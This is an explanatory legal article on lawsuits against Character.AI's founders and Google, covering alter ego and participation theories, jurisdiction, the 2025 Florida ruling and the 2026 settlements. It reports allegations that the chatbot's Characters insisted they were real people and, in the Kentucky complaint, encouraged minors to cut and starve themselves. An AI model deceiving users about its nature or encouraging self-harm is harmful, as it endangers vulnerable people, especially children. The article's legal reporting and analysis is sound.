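# Personal liability claims against Character.AI co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas

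## The founders, their chatbot and the law on suing individuals

Since October 2024, several families and the state of Kentucky have sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, over harm that the company's companion chatbot, Character.AI, allegedly did to children and teenagers. No court has found either founder liable.

Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first suit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of using the app. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle several of the families' cases, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Kentucky filed its own case the same month, and it is still at an early stage. The state's attorney general was filing an unredacted version of the complaint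 in October 2026, as Horwitz (2026) reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

### From LaMDA to Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas were engineers at Google. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two men worked together on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a large language model that Google trained on human dialogue and stories so that it could hold open-ended conversations.

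In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized Garcia's allegations about the founders' departure from Google. In 2021 the founders wanted to release LaMDA to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had worried that users would read too much into the model's output. People usually assume that a sentence in their own language comes from someone who means it and can answer for it, but a language model's output has no such person behind it. Google still encouraged both men to stay and keep developing the technology. According to Garcia, they began work on a startup while Google still employed them, then left in November 2021 and formed Character Technologies.

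Plaintiffs cite this episode as evidence of what the founders knew. If Google told two engineers that a conversational model was not safe enough for the public, and they then left and sold a similar one, a plaintiff can argue that they understood the risk and took it anyway. The argument has a gap, though, because Garcia described a general worry that people would read too much into machine text, not a warning that a chatbot might harm a vulnerable teenager.

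The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026) quotes an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer explained Google's caution. He said large companies were nervous about products that "can say anything". He guessed that Google had weighed the risks against the potential gains, and he thought a startup could move faster. He said the aim was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky reads this as an admission of haste. Many startup founders say roughly the same about their former employers, and taken alone it doesn't show that Shazeer expected anyone to get hurt.

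The Kentucky and Florida cases give different accounts of when Google said no. Kentucky places the decision after June 2022, when a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine announced publicly that LaMDA showed signs of sentience. But the founders had left Google seven months earlier, and Kentucky dates the founding of Character Technologies to 2021, so only the order of events in the Florida case makes sense. Lemoine's announcement may still be relevant to what the founders knew, since it came three months before they launched, though they would have followed it from outside Google.

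Character.AI opened to the public on 16 September 2022. Kentucky alleges that the founders knew it was not ready because they had not finished the further safety work they had endorsed in a paper on LaMDA that February.

Users of the app chat with "Characters", which may imitate fictional people or celebrities, or play a role such as an interviewer. Users can also create a Character by entering a name and a description, though the company's model and training data still largely determine how it responds. The service is free, with a paid tier at $9.99 a month. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies designed the chats to feel like messaging another person. She alleged that an ellipsis appears while the Character "types", its lines contain stutters and filler noises, and many Characters insist that they are real people if a user asks.

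Investors valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The company released a mobile app in May 2023, and by Garcia's count people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by November 2024. Kentucky puts the number of monthly users at over 20 million.

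The totals cover all ages, so it is much less clear how many of these people were children. In January 2024 the site had about 3.5 million visitors a day, the vast majority aged 16 to 30, a range that includes some minors and many adults. There is better evidence about who the product was open to. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and up. Kentucky also points to chatbots modelled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, which are shows for much younger children. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s the following month. Kentucky replies that a child can get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate.

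Neither founder was still at Character.AI by then. Shazeer had been chief executive and De Freitas president until August 2024, when Google licensed the company's technology and rehired them both. NBC Chicago reported at the time that they joined DeepMind, Google's AI unit. Shazeer became a co-lead of Google's Gemini models and then, in June 2026, announced a move to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Harrison Dupré notes that he was working there by October. De Freitas's current post is unconfirmed, and the last firm information about it comes from the August 2024 announcement.

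### Two ways past limited liability

A corporation is legally a separate person. It owns its own property, owes its own debts and pays court-ordered damages from its own money. Under limited liability, its shareholders can generally lose only what they invested. The usual argument for this rule is that people would start and fund far fewer risky businesses if they could lose their homes when a business failed.

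A family that wins a judgment against Character Technologies can collect from the company, but not necessarily from Shazeer or De Freitas. Whether the founders are personally liable becomes a pressing question when the company is short of money, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

One of the two main ways to hold a founder personally liable is through personal participation. An officer who commits a wrongful act, or directs others to commit it, is liable for it even when acting for the company. Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts but has never protected anyone from liability for their own wrongs, so this rule is not an exception to it. For example, a van driver who runs a red light on a delivery and hits a pedestrian is liable even though the van and the parcel belong to the employer, who will usually be liable as well. The same rule applies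 to a chief executive. The plaintiff has to point to something the executive did or ordered, because holding a job title or shares is not enough.

This can be hard to prove with software, because many people write a chatbot and a language model's behaviour comes from its training data as well as its code. A plaintiff would need to show that a particular founder made a specific choice, such as releasing the product without a certain safeguard, and that this choice led to the injury.

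The other route is alter ego, also called piercing the corporate veil. The plaintiff asks the court to disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner on the ground that the owner disregarded it. Typical evidence is that the owner paid private bills from the company's account, or set up the company with no assets so that creditors would have nothing to collect. A federal court in Florida found that a parent corporation had "exercised complete domination" over a marketing company in a case where the parent's payments essentially went to cover the smaller firm's bills as they came due.

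To hold an owner liable as a company's alter ego, Florida courts require proof that the owner dominated the company and misused the corporate form, and that the misuse caused the injury. Quoting earlier rulings, the Florida district court noted that one or two people may own and control all of a company's stock without the company being a fraud or their alter ego, and that those who do business through a corporation may rely on its protection unless they formed or used it for an illegal, fraudulent or otherwise unjust purpose. That standard is hard to meet when the company is a venture-backed startup with a real product. If a plaintiff does meet it, the owner can be liable for the company's debts, including those arising from things the owner had no part in.

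Suppose an engineer founds a company that makes electric scooters. She writes the braking software herself, sees it fail in tests on wet roads, and ships it anyway. A rider crashes in the rain and breaks a hip. The company has kept proper books and its own bank account, bought insurance, and held enough money to pay its bills. The rider can sue the engineer for her own carelessness with the brakes, and may well win. An alter ego claim against her fails because she never treated the company's money as her own or used the company to cheat anyone.

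Plaintiffs suing the Character.AI founders have drafted their complaints to support both routes to personal liability, participation and alter ego. To show participation, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that each founder "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the language model and directed employees in the conduct at issue. The state also calls the defendants one another's alter egos and describes Shazeer as a majority shareholder, though press estimates from 2024 put his stake at 30 to 40 percent. The complaint alleges more loosely that each founder "formulated, directed, controlled, had the authority to control, or participated in" the company's practices. Someone who had authority over a decision but never used it did not participate in the decision in the ordinary sense, so the founders' liability could depend heavily on which of those verbs Kentucky proves.

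### Personal jurisdiction and the motion to dismiss

A court can't consider either theory of liability until it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. Without it, the court must dismiss the defendant, however strong the rest of the case is. Kentucky says both founders live in California, but the plaintiffs in the two leading cases sued in Florida and Kentucky.

To decide whether it has jurisdiction over an out-of-state defendant, a federal court in Florida first checks the state's long-arm statute, which lists the kinds of connection with Florida that let its courts reach an outsider. The court then checks that exercising jurisdiction would be consistent with the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. This usually requires that the defendant deliberately directed some activity at the state and that the lawsuit grows out of that activity. A company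 that offers an app to Floridians and takes subscription money from them meets this requirement fairly easily, but an engineer who wrote the app's code in California may not, because a company's dealings with a state do not automatically count as those of its officers.

Kentucky claims a direct link between the founders and the state. It argues that they were involved in designing, marketing or operating a product meant for use by Kentucky residents, and that the defendants have done business in the state since September 2022. The argument's weakness is that the same could be said of almost every state, since the app was available across the country. A plaintiff can instead argue alter ego, under which the company's contacts with the state become the founder's too if founder and company are really one. The doctrine can be used to bring a founder into court or to hold the founder liable, and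 a plaintiff who uses it only for the first purpose must still prove liability in full.

The jurisdiction problem would mostly disappear in California, where courts can hear nearly any claim against the state's residents. If a Florida court dismisses a founder for lack of jurisdiction, the plaintiff can generally sue him again in his home state, as long as the deadline for suing has not passed.

Defendants usually raise these points in a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim before anyone hears evidence. If the defendant argues that the complaint states no valid claim, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in it are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the claim is plausible. The judge doesn't have to accept legal conclusions, so a plaintiff can't defeat the motion merely by writing that the defendant "was negligent".

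A motion over jurisdiction differs because the judge may look beyond the complaint. The plaintiff must first allege enough facts to support the court's power. The defendant can contest those facts with affidavits, which are sworn written statements, and the plaintiff must then respond with evidence. If the evidence conflicts, the judge draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. Sometimes the judge allows jurisdictional discovery before ruling, which is evidence-gathering limited to the question of the court's power.

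A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the motion fails, the case moves on to full discovery and perhaps a trial, where the plaintiff has to prove them. Much of the history above has not been proved, because Garcia's case settled before a jury could test it. The founders' departure from Google in 2021 and return in 2024 are matters of public record, but Garcia alleged that they started their company while still on Google's payroll. She also alleged that Google "invented and initially built" the model behind Character.AI. She made that claim "on information and belief", which means that she believed it but did not know it first-hand.

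## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the claims against the founders and the 2025 ruling

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, Garcia (2024) accused them of negligence, deceptive trade practices, designing a dangerous product and failing to warn parents about it, among other wrongs. She amended the complaint in November 2024, and Judge Anne Conway ruled on the amended version in May 2025.

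### What the founders allegedly did

Garcia's account of the founders begins at Google, where De Freitas led the team that developed LaMDA. She alleged that the two men tried to persuade Google to build their chatbot into Google Assistant, and that Google considered a public demonstration before it said no. She also alleged that "multiple sources" had warned them against simply releasing such products to consumers. She did not name the sources in that allegation, which she made on information and belief.

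Garcia alleged that the founders and Google understood that the two men would have to leave Google to get around its policies, and that Character Technologies then became the "vehicle" for technology Google would end up controlling. This allegation became one of the most important against the founders because Garcia later had to argue that they had formed the company for an improper purpose.

The amended complaint also alleged that each founder personally coded much of the model and directed the company's staff. Kentucky made the same allegation in nearly the same words more than a year later.

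Garcia's account ends with the founders' return to Google in August 2024. She alleged that Google paid $2.7 billion, hired the company's most valuable employees along with the founders, and left behind "a shell of a company". Character Technologies then stopped building its own models and turned to open-source ones such as Meta's Llama. In her original complaint, Garcia compared the deal with Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, two other AI startups, and suggested that large companies structure deals this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Her point was not that the founders had emptied the company so that its victims could collect nothing.

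On 24 January 2025, both founders moved to dismiss the claims. De Freitas said Garcia may have sued him in "a misguided 'kitchen sink' effort to cover all bases", or to pressure the other defendants, as Law360 reported in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Shazeer said he could not be liable, either personally or as an officer, for harm from the company's services. Both men also objected that the complaint grouped the defendants together without specifying which facts supported each claim against each of them. Judge Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but found that it gave each defendant fair notice.

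### Alter ego as a route to jurisdiction

The founders' main objection was that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia originally argued that it did because the defendants marketed Character.AI to Floridians and had emailed her son several times. By the time of the ruling, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, she had conceded that neither the state's long-arm statute nor the Due Process Clause allowed jurisdiction over the founders. She relied only on an alter ego theory, arguing that the court had jurisdiction over Character Technologies and that the founders and the company were effectively the same.

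Garcia therefore had to meet all three parts of Florida's alter ego test: domination so thorough that the company had no independent existence, use of the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and injury caused by that misuse. Judge Conway listed the allegations that might help Garcia without going through the parts one at a time. Some of those allegations fit the test much better than others.

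To show domination, Garcia alleged that the founders controlled the company's practices, wrote much of the model and told employees what to do. The same would be true of many startup founders. Directing staff is a chief executive's job, and a company can have a forceful chief executive and still exist independently of him. Garcia also alleged that the company raised $193 million, which may weaken the claim of domination because outside investors who invest that much usually want some say in how a company is run.

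To show improper purpose, Garcia claimed that the founders set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. But those rules were one company's internal policy, and engineers are generally free to leave an employer and build something it refused to release. The earlier rulings that Judge Conway quoted require intentional wrongdoing through the corporate form, such as defrauding creditors. Garcia's argument would have been stronger if she could prove that the founders knew the chatbot was dangerous to children and used a new company to shield themselves and Google from blame.

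The third part was probably the hardest. Garcia could argue that the app would not have existed without the company, but the alleged harm came from the chatbot's design and would have been the same if the founders had sold the chatbot in their own names. The "shell" allegation also has a timing problem. Her son died in February 2024, about five months before the Google deal, so the deal could at most have left less money to pay a judgment.

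The 2025 ruling went against the founders largely because their affidavits didn't address alter ego. They said they hadn't known Garcia was relying on that theory, which is understandable, since the phrase never appears in her amended complaint. They argued against it in their reply brief but attached no sworn evidence. Judge Conway therefore had only the complaint to consider on this point, and she found that it contained allegations that "conceivably could support an alter-ego theory".

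She denied the founders' motions without prejudice. They could refile after 90 days, which gave Garcia time to take jurisdictional discovery.

The May 2025 order did not settle whether the court had jurisdiction over either founder, although some accounts report that it did. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers wrote that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction due to their personal involvement". The order contains no such finding, and the theory Judge Conway considered was alter ego, not personal involvement. The lawyers were right that the founders remained defendants, but later in the order Judge Conway wrote "if the Court has jurisdiction" when discussing them.

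### Footnote 11 and personal participation

Those words come from footnote 11, the only place where the order addresses the founders' argument that the negligence claims against them failed because Garcia did not allege that they took part in or directed the negligent conduct. Judge Conway replied that her jurisdiction over them, if any, rested on treating the company's acts as theirs.

The judge did not say whether a founder who codes much of a model and directs the staff is liable for the harm it causes, apparently because she didn't need to. If the founders were the company's alter egos, its negligence was theirs regardless of what each man did, and if not, they would leave the Florida case anyway.

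That is unfortunate for anyone who wants to know how the law treats AI developers, because participation was the more natural theory for these facts. Garcia's allegations about coding and directing might well have survived a motion to dismiss. She would have needed more at trial, because she didn't identify a particular safety decision that either man made.

### The other rulings

De Freitas adopted all of Character Technologies' arguments, and every defendant argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. If the company had won on that point, the claims against the founders would have failed too. Judge Conway instead let nearly all the claims go ahead.

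Judge Conway's rulings on speech and product liability drew the most criticism. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, called the decision "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected to the speech ruling in particular. Its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describes her First Amendment analysis as cursory.

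| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The company may assert its users' right to receive speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the model's output is speech | Goldman: words strung together are speech by definition. FIRE: the First Amendment protects expression made with AI as it does expression made with any other tool |
| Product or service | Character.AI is a product so far as a claim concerns defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it | Goldman: product liability should never cover intangible things, and an app's design is itself expression |
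| Duty of care | The defendants owed a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control | Goldman expects the parties to argue this again once there is evidence |
| Failure to warn | The claim survives, since Garcia says she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | Goldman asks whether a parent who didn't use the app would have seen a warning |
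| Deceptive practices | The claim survives, since Characters allegedly insisted that they were real and her son believed it | Goldman: this is editorial content or gameplay, not marketing |
| Unjust enrichment | The claim survives, since access to the app may not have been adequate payment for her son's data | Goldman: courts don't normally ask whether a bargain was adequate, and almost every business keeps user data |
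| Emotional distress | Dismissed, because the conduct was not outrageous enough in law and was not directed at Garcia herself | Goldman wanted a fuller explanation |

In their speech argument, the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but Judge Conway said they hadn't explained the resemblance. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who distinguished between an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to remove certain posts and an AI tool that itself determines what to remove. In the second case, it is less clear that any person has expressed anything.

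Goldman thinks it absurd to doubt that text is speech, but he accepts that a court could ask who is speaking, which is fairly close to the judge's concern. She left the question open, so Garcia's lawyers overstated this ruling too when they announced that the outputs "are not protected speech".

On product liability, the judge relied partly on a Florida case about a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver. The trial court in that case treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff claimed that its design distracted the driver. Garcia likewise complained that Character.AI didn't check users' ages, lacked a reporting mechanism, gave its Characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Goldman replies that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the human mannerisms, which are mostly words a Character writes.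 But a missing age check can be described without mentioning anything a chatbot said.

### The founders try again

Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal immediately. A federal judge can allow this when a debatable legal question controls the case and an early answer might end it much sooner. FIRE submitted a supporting brief in June 2025, but Judge Conway denied all four requests from outsiders to file briefs, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). She then denied the companies permission to appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said the case would go forward even if the higher court reversed her.

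By mid-August, Shazeer had handed Garcia about 430 documents, and her lawyers had given notice that they wanted to question him under oath. They also asked the judge to order both founders to produce tax returns and bank statements, as MLex reported in *Florida parents seek Character.AI founders' financial records in teen suicide lawsuit* (2025). These records could show whether a founder had mixed his own money with the company's. Garcia had amended her complaint again in July to add her son's father as a plaintiff, but she did not change the allegations against Shazeer.

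The founders renewed their motions on 19 August. In *Character.AI cofounders fight 'alter-ego' theory in US lawsuit over teen's suicide*, Miller (2025) summarised their evidence that the company observed corporate formalities, hired more than 100 people and raised money from several independent investors. Garcia (2025) attached Shazeer's motion to *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, her statement to a US Senate subcommittee. The motion describes a board that met regularly and kept its own records, an outside accounting firm, and offices that the company leased in its own name. Investors provided nearly $50 million around 2021 and another $150 million in March 2023. The staff grew from about 10 in the summer of 2022 to about 150 when Shazeer left. He invested a small amount of his own money once, through a formal share purchase, and received only a salary and shares.

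Most of this evidence comes from Shazeer's sworn declaration, and he had an obvious interest in the outcome. Still, board minutes, leases and funding rounds can be checked against records, so inventing them would have been risky. If the evidence was accurate, Garcia had very little chance of proving domination. She also faced a heavier burden than in May. Shazeer's lawyers cited rulings that a plaintiff who has had jurisdictional discovery must prove jurisdiction by a preponderance of the evidence and can't rely on allegations alone.

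Shazeer denied an improper purpose, saying that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure. He said he left because he saw a chance to show how popular and useful the technology could be in an entertainment app, and that he didn't consider returning to Google for nearly two years. His lawyers added that even if he had left to avoid Google's safety rules, that would not be misuse of a corporation under Florida law. The legal argument is more convincing than his denial because it doesn't depend on why he left.

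Shazeer also argued that Florida's alter ego exception applies only when the company is itself a resident of the state, and Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation based in California. This argument could have ended the matter without any of this evidence. He cited several decisions by federal judges in southern Florida. In one, from July 2025, the judge rejected the alter ego theory even though the company had an office in Florida and had registered to do business there. These rulings did not bind Judge Conway, and in May she had described the exception more broadly, as covering any corporation subject to the court's power. But she had also quoted a Florida appeal court's reference to "the resident corporation". The argument would have helped De Freitas just as much if she had accepted it.

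Garcia answered in September that the founders knew the danger, dominated the company's management and "actively participated" in the misconduct, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). Proof of participation would have helped her show that the founders were liable, but it would have helped less with jurisdiction because she had already conceded that their own contacts with Florida were not enough.

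Garcia was still arguing in December that a co-founder could not leave the case. Both founders were still defendants, but they had filed separate motions, as MLex reported in *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). This is probably why Capriel (2025), in *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*, refers only to "the co-founder." It is not certain which founder Garcia was answering.

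### The settlement

The parties apparently settled before Judge Conway decided the renewed motions. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a dated list of its reports on the case, has no entry for a ruling between the December argument and the January settlement. Both founders were parties to the settlement, so she had evidently not dismissed either.

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) quotes the filing as describing a "mediated settlement in principle", which the parties still had to finalise.

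The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement was still pending in late February, when the judge ordered an Orlando law firm to produce documents supporting its claim to a share of the money as a fee.

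Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The parties did not disclose the terms, and it is not publicly known whether Shazeer or De Freitas personally paid anything or the companies paid for all the defendants.

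## Google's part in the Florida case

Google joined the settlement after failing in May 2025 to get Garcia's claims against it dismissed. It did not own Character Technologies or publish the app, so she needed a legal theory that could hold a company liable for its part in someone else's product. Judge Conway let two go forward: component part manufacturer liability, and aiding and abetting. Both relied on the founders' work at Google and on what Google later sold to their start-up.

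### The cloud contract and the licensing deal

Shazeer said in a sworn declaration that Character Technologies got the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, rather than Google, until March 2023. Garcia attached the declaration to her Senate testimony.

Character.AI signed a contract with Google Cloud in May 2023. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google supplied specialised chips for running language models and received a convertible note in exchange, which is a loan that can turn into shares. Google therefore stood to gain if the start-up became more valuable. Shazeer said that the company had considered another provider and chose Google through a competitive process. Garcia disputed that the two sides had bargained at arm's length.

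Character Technologies announced the second deal, reported at $2.7 billion, on 2 August 2024. Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model, rehired both founders and gave up its note. The licence left the company free to license the model to others, but the defendants told Judge Conway in April 2025 that Google was the only licensee.

About 30 researchers from Character.AI's staff of roughly 130 moved to Google with the founders, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that days later, at a staff retreat, about 100 employees grilled the new interim chief executive, previously the general counsel, about the company's future.

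Most of Google's $2.7 billion probably went to Character.AI's shareholders in general, although Garcia told the court that Google paid it to Shazeer and De Freitas. The Batch reported that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. Buying out every shareholder at $88 a share would have cost around $2.5 billion. Shazeer was a large shareholder, and Garcia put his payment at $750 million to $1 billion in her original complaint.

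The Justice Department has looked into antitrust concerns about the licence, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*. The centre advised Garcia's lawyers.

### Garcia's account and Google's answer

Garcia saw the two deals as later steps in a plan to develop a risky product outside Google. By her account, Google was falling behind in AI but did not want to damage its brand by releasing an unsafe chatbot itself. It therefore supported the founders from a distance and brought them and their technology back once the product had an audience.

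Some of the evidence fits this account badly. Garcia herself says that Google encouraged the founders to stay, and Character.AI then bought its computing from Google's rivals for more than a year. Shazeer said that he met Meta, OpenAI and xAI before deciding to return to Google. He had an interest in saying so, but Garcia's original complaint also cited press reports that Character.AI had sought deals with other large technology firms. It seems at least as likely that Google regretted losing two valuable engineers and paid heavily to get them back. That would not clear Google, because a company can knowingly help to sell a dangerous product without having planned it from the start.

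Despite its price, Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI matters less to liability than its cloud contract with the company. The deal came after the death of Garcia's son, so she could use it only as evidence of the alleged plan. Under the cloud contract, Google became a supplier within a month after he began using the app in April 2023.

Google argued in January 2025 that it had "no role" in the death. It said its links to the start-up as an investor, cloud provider and former employer were "far too tenuously connected" to the harm (Insurance Journal, 2025). José Castañeda, a Google spokesman, called the two companies "completely separate, unrelated" and said Google had never helped to design or manage Character.AI's model or used it in Google products. Google also said it held no ownership stake in Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys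 Targaryen chatbot's role*.

Google's description of itself as "unrelated" to Character.AI is strange, because Google had held the start-up's convertible note and licensed its model. Its denial that it designed or ran the chatbot is more plausible, but Garcia never got to test that denial at trial.

Sheila Leunig, a lawyer who advises AI start-ups, said Garcia would have to show that Google was running Character.AI and made business decisions that led to the death, according to a Bloomberg report that Insurance Journal republished. Two months later, Judge Conway allowed two theories that require less, since under either one a supplier can be liable without running its customer's business.

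### Component part manufacturer liability

A company that supplies part of a product can be liable for harm the product causes in two situations. In the first, the part itself is defective and causes the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participates in building its part into the product, and the combination is defective and causes the harm.

A company that sells non-defective batteries to a vacuum cleaner maker is generally not liable if the vacuum cleaner maker puts the battery beside a hot motor and the machine catches fire. The battery company may be liable if its own engineers helped choose that position.

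Google argued that Garcia had identified no proprietary Google part inside Character.AI. Judge Conway partly agreed. Google had made technology underlying LaMDA public, and if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies used something similar, Google had not supplied a component. The judge cited a case in which a generic drug maker's choice to use a label identical to another company's did not by itself make that company a component supplier.

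That limit matters to AI companies because, if publishing research made a company a component supplier, Google could be liable for any competitor's chatbot that uses the transformer.

Garcia got past the limit because she alleged more than similarity. She said Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to Character.AI's development, and that the founders' company built the product on "Google's architecture". She cited the cloud contract to show that Google took part in the integration. She alleged the company needed Google's infrastructure to build and maintain its products, and that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips.

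Judge Conway contrasted this "considerable level of involvement" with a case about a firm that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That court did not consider joint design enough, since manufacturers design most components to work inside a finished product. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led her son to read too much into what it wrote.

The integration step is the least convincing part of the ruling. Renting out chips is different from helping a customer build a model into an app, and the judge did not explain how one amounted to the other. The public had also been using Character.AI for about eight months before the cloud contract. If Shazeer is right about Microsoft and Oracle, the product existed without Google's chips, though it might not have grown as large.

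Shazeer's declaration also undercuts the claim that Google supplied a component. He said that he and his colleagues developed a new model after leaving Google, and that it drew on research he had published there but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. He signed the declaration in August 2025, three months after the ruling, to support his motion to dismiss. If the evidence had supported his account, Garcia would have been left with roughly the version of her theory that Judge Conway had already rejected.

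Matt Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, said it was "historic" that Google could be liable as a parts manufacturer "for supplying the digital infrastructure" behind the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). He went further than the judge, who treated Google's models as the component and the infrastructure as evidence that Google had helped to integrate them. This part of the ruling poses much less risk to a cloud provider that contributes no model.

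Sayidali argues in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* that suppliers who customise a model and help build it into someone else's product should check that the finished system is safe or make safety tests a condition of the deal.

### Aiding and abetting

Under the second theory, Google could be liable even if it had not made any part of Character.AI. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong and that Google knew about it and gave substantial assistance.

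Google could be liable for aiding only if Character Technologies was itself liable. The claim did not depend on either founder being personally liable, so Google could have remained a defendant even if the court had dismissed both men for lack of jurisdiction.

Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability claim, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect it knew nothing about. Judge Conway disagreed, reasoning that a plaintiff can still prove the helper knew of the defect, even if strict liability doesn't require proof that the manufacturer did.

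The helper must have actual knowledge. It isn't enough that Google should have known or recklessly ignored warning signs. But a plaintiff can prove knowledge through circumstantial evidence, and the judge compared Garcia's allegations with a case against Wells Fargo over a customer's Ponzi scheme. A fraud investigator at the bank had examined the customer's accounts and quickly concluded that they showed unusual activity. An appeals court held that facts like these could support an inference that the bank knew of the scheme.

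Garcia alleged that internal Google reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had researched the dangers of Google's AI models. Judge Conway concluded that these allegations, if true, showed more than that Google had ignored warning signs, and could support a plausible inference that it knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

Google's best precedent on assistance was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. The plaintiffs had accused Twitter and other platforms of aiding the terrorist group ISIS, whose members used the platforms to post material and reach followers. The Court ruled for the platforms because their services were open to everyone and their algorithms recommended ISIS's posts in the same way as any other content.

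Judge Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because Garcia alleged that Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. She also noted that Garcia emphasized how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, cited *Taamneh* against this ruling in a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They objected that the judge had allowed liability to rest on providing cloud services. Their concern was reasonable, because any cloud provider will adapt its service for a large enough customer. If adapting a service were enough for liability, the exception for routine business services would protect providers only when they dealt with small customers. The ruling is easier to defend if tailored help counts against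 a supplier mainly when the supplier also knows what is wrong with the product.

Garcia's lawyers read the ruling more broadly. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes it as a way forward for claims against technology giants that provide "funds and digital infrastructure" for harmful products. But Judge Conway discussed assistance in terms of computing, and she did not suggest that investing in a company is enough.

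### Whether Google knew enough

The founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, and Shazeer co-wrote a 2022 paper on it that, as Garcia describes it, warned of the need for guardrails against "harmful suggestions". This is fairly strong evidence of what Character Technologies knew, because the founders were its two most senior officers. It is weaker evidence against Google, because they worked elsewhere from November 2021 until August 2024, and Google did not automatically know what they learned about their own chatbot in those years.

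Garcia therefore had to rely on what people still at Google knew, and the research she cited concerned an earlier model. This differs importantly from the Wells Fargo case, where the investigator had looked at the fraudster's own accounts. The judge cited no comparable Google investigation of Character.AI. A company can also know that a type of product is risky without knowing that a particular one is defective, just as a tyre company can know that people die on motorcycles without knowing that one customer's motorcycles have bad brakes.

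How much this hurts Garcia's case depends on the defect. Google's research on LaMDA could not have revealed that another company's app would lack an age check or a reporting tool. The research had more to do with the chatbot's human-like manner. In September 2025, Garcia filed a declaration by Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google until the company fired her in December 2020. Gebru quoted a paper she had co-written in 2020, which warned that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". Character.AI fits that description well, but the warning came almost two years before the app existed.

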